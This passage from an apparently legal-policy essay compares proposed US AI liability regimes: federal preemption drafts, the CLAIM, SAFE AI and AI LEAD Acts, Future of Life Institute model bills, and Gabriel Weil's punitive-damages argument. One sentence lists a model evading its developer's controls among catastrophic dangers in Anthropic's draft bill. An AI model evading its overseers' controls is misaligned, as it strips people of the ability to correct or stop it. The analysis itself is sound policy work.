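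The test is fair in principle but difficult to apply. Judges would have to read the agency's records and decide what it had considered, and the Fosamax litigation shows how long judges can disagree about a single letter. If they relied on the official category of review instead, they could repeat the Sprint Fidelis problem, where a supplement brought the same protection as an original approval.

Kierans and colleagues also see a role for federal certification, with limits on liability as an incentive to join. Their model is the Price-Anderson Act, which caps nuclear operators' liability for an accident at the maximum insurance available to the industry. They point out that a cap limits what a company pays without limiting the harm. Unlike full immunity, though, a cap backed by insurance gives victims a source of payment.

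### What the federal drafts mean for tort claims

Several proposals from 2026 would create federal duties for AI developers and override some state law. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) covers talks among Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) analyzes Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act.

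| Draft | What developers would have to do | Reported effect on state law | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obernolte–Trahan | Address and disclose catastrophic risks | No state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years | Draft released in June 2026 and since revised |
| Senate negotiators | Design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks | Overrides state AI laws | No published text as of mid-September 2026 |
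| Anthropic | Undergo periodic outside evaluations | Preempts some state AI laws | Politico published it in October 2026 |
| Trump America AI Act | Take care to prevent foreseeable harm, or face liability | Preempts some state AI rules but allows stronger protections | Discussion draft from March 2026 |

Congress could override state AI laws, such as California's law on safety frameworks, without blocking tort claims like the warehouse owner's negligence suit. But courts can treat tort duties as state "requirements," as they did in *Riegel*, so a clause that overrides state requirements may block lawsuits even if it never mentions them.

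The wording that Law360 quotes from the Obernolte–Trahan draft would probably not block ordinary negligence claims, because negligence law applies to everyone rather than targeting AI development. It would be more likely to block a state statute that made AI developers specifically liable. The clause might therefore preserve existing tort law while stopping states from improving it for three years. Trahan has since revised the proposal, called the FRONTIER Act, and Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that the new version would not override stronger state laws.

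Either side in a tort case could use the Senate draft. An injured person might argue that a developer had broken both its federal duty of care and a matching state duty, as in a parallel claim over a medical device. The developer might reply that Congress had replaced the state duty with the federal one. Nobody outside the talks could tell which argument was better without a published text. Congress could avoid the problem with a clause that explicitly preserves tort claims. Blackburn's draft has a general savings clause, which Barnes & Thornburg thinks may leave substantial room for general state laws, such as consumer protection laws.

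Anthropic's draft would be a poor basis for a compliance defense under Sharkey's test. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine developers and their models, and the developers could pay them as long as payment did not depend on the results. The government could block a model only if the model foreseeably and imminently threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that these limits might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is today.

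A model could pass such a review even if its developer had been careless about the risk of $5 million or $500 million losses. Passing would mean that the government had found no imminent catastrophe, not that the developer had taken reasonable care. Similarly, the FDA warned Medtronic in writing that clearing the pacemaker lead did not mean approving it.

### Liability instead of regulation

Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, want developers to be liable when their products cause harm. They argue that existing liability law would work better than new regulation. This position is hard to combine with a safe harbor because, if lawsuits are the alternative to regulation, a law that blocks them has to provide some other check.

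Existing law may be too weak for this role, though. Eastland reports that few precedents settle who pays when an AI agent causes damage, or how careful its developer must be. Developers and users can also blame each other, because both influence what an agent does. Calo doubts that courts will impose strict liability on AI makers if the courts see AI as socially useful. Without strict liability, plaintiffs would have to prove negligence while the industry is still working out what counts as reasonable care.

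Several bills would make that easier. On October 7, 2026, Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, or CLAIM Act. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the bill would clarify developers' liability when their agents cause harm and make it easier for third parties to sue. The warehouse owner is such a third party, because the owner never agreed to a contract with the developer or used its model.

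The SAFE AI Act, another discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer. It would also increase oversight by putting government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced a narrower bill on hacking. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reports that it would make the developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable. An earlier Senate bill, the *AI LEAD Act*, covers developers and deployers more generally. It would create a federal right to sue and restrict contract terms that limit liability. A federal right to sue could create uniform national rules without shielding developers from liability, but only if Congress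 also overrode conflicting state rules.

### The Future of Life Institute's model bills

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, has written two model bills for states. One, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, would settle whether software is a product by declaring frontier models products and their developers manufacturers. A developer would not be treated as the manufacturer if it proved that someone else had altered the model in an unforeseeable way and that the alteration caused the harm.

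The product bill explicitly rejects a compliance defense. Following a regulation, a voluntary standard or an industry practice "does not by itself defeat liability." A court would still consider whether the developer's safety protocols were reasonable for the model's abilities and foreseeable risks, along with the developer's testing and whether people could realistically have stopped the model in time. A good safety framework could therefore help a developer, while a weak one could count against it even if the developer had followed it fully.

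The bill would also require developers to keep test results, logs and incident reports for at least six years after release. If a developer could not produce records relevant to a claim, the court could assume that those records would have hurt the developer's case. The Sprint Fidelis patients had no such help when they could not see Medtronic's manufacturing specifications, although their problem was access to records, not a failure to keep them.

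The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarizes the institute's other bill, which goes further by making frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes. The threshold is at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure, in one event or over 12 months. Victims would not have to prove that the developer was careless or that its model was defective. Companies that only deploy a model would be exempt, whereas the product bill could make them share liability with the developer.

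This bill is almost the reverse of SB 3444. It has a sharp cutoff at a similar threshold, but the developer's liability rises there instead of disappearing. If a court found that the model had caused the Chicago attack, the developer would owe damages for the 120 deaths even if it had tested in dozens of languages. If the attack killed 60 people, their families would have to prove negligence or a defect, as usual.

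The institute argues that victims can't prove their claims because they can't see the evidence, which a few companies hold. Strict liability would solve only part of this problem. Families would no longer need to show which test a careful developer would have run, but they would still have to show that the model had contributed to the attack, and the developer might also hold the logs they need to show that.

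A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI gives the usual economic argument for strict liability, which is that a company will create too many risks if it doesn't pay for those it imposes on others. But AI developers also produce benefits they can't charge for, such as medical discoveries that other companies build on. A developer that paid for all the harm but collected only some of the benefit might hold back a model that would have done more good than harm. Restricting strict liability to catastrophes limits this effect but doesn't help when a developer can't pay. The institute's summary lists neither a compensation fund nor an insurance requirement.

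### Weil's case for tort law

Gabriel Weil, the Touro law professor who criticized SB 3444, makes a more general argument for liability in *Your AI Breaks It?*, which compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite and keeping a tiger. The law imposes strict liability for both because they are uncommon and remain dangerous even when people take care. Training frontier models is uncommon but using them is not, so Calo's doubt about whether judges would accept the comparison seems justified.

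Strict liability would still not deter a disaster too large for the developer to pay for. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from AI* (2024), Weil suggests addressing this with punitive damages in smaller cases. If an accident shows that a developer risked something much worse, the court would add an amount for the disaster that did not happen.

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing a $50 million accident and a one-in-ten-million chance of causing a pandemic that does $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm from the pandemic is $1 million, but the developer would go bankrupt long before paying $10 trillion. If a court added $100 million in punitive damages for the $50 million accident, the developer's expected payment would rise by 1% of $100 million, or $1 million, which equals the expected harm from the pandemic. The developer would then have a financial reason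 to prevent the pandemic as well as the accident.

The arithmetic works only if someone can estimate the chance of the pandemic. If the true figure were one in a million, the right addition would be $1 billion, and no jury could reliably tell the two apart. Courts also normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, so Weil's plan would require a change in the law in most states. Some disasters may also occur without a smaller accident with a similar cause happening first. Still, the proposal addresses a problem that ordinary damages cannot, and even a rough estimate might deter developers better than treating the risk as zero.

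Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas argues the opposite, and *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) responds to him. Frazier fears that different liability rules in each state would slow innovation and put smaller developers at a disadvantage. He also thinks ordinary tort law is premature while AI norms are so new. Small companies do have less money for lawyers, and a frontier developer cannot easily build a different model for each state. But drug companies already sell the same products under 50 sets of tort rules, and Michigan's immunity did little to change that. Courts can also help develop new norms by deciding modest claims before a much larger accident occurs.

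The punitive damages Weil proposes also depend on those modest claims. If a safe harbor blocked the suit over the $50 million accident, the court would have no case in which to award the other $100 million in punitive damages.
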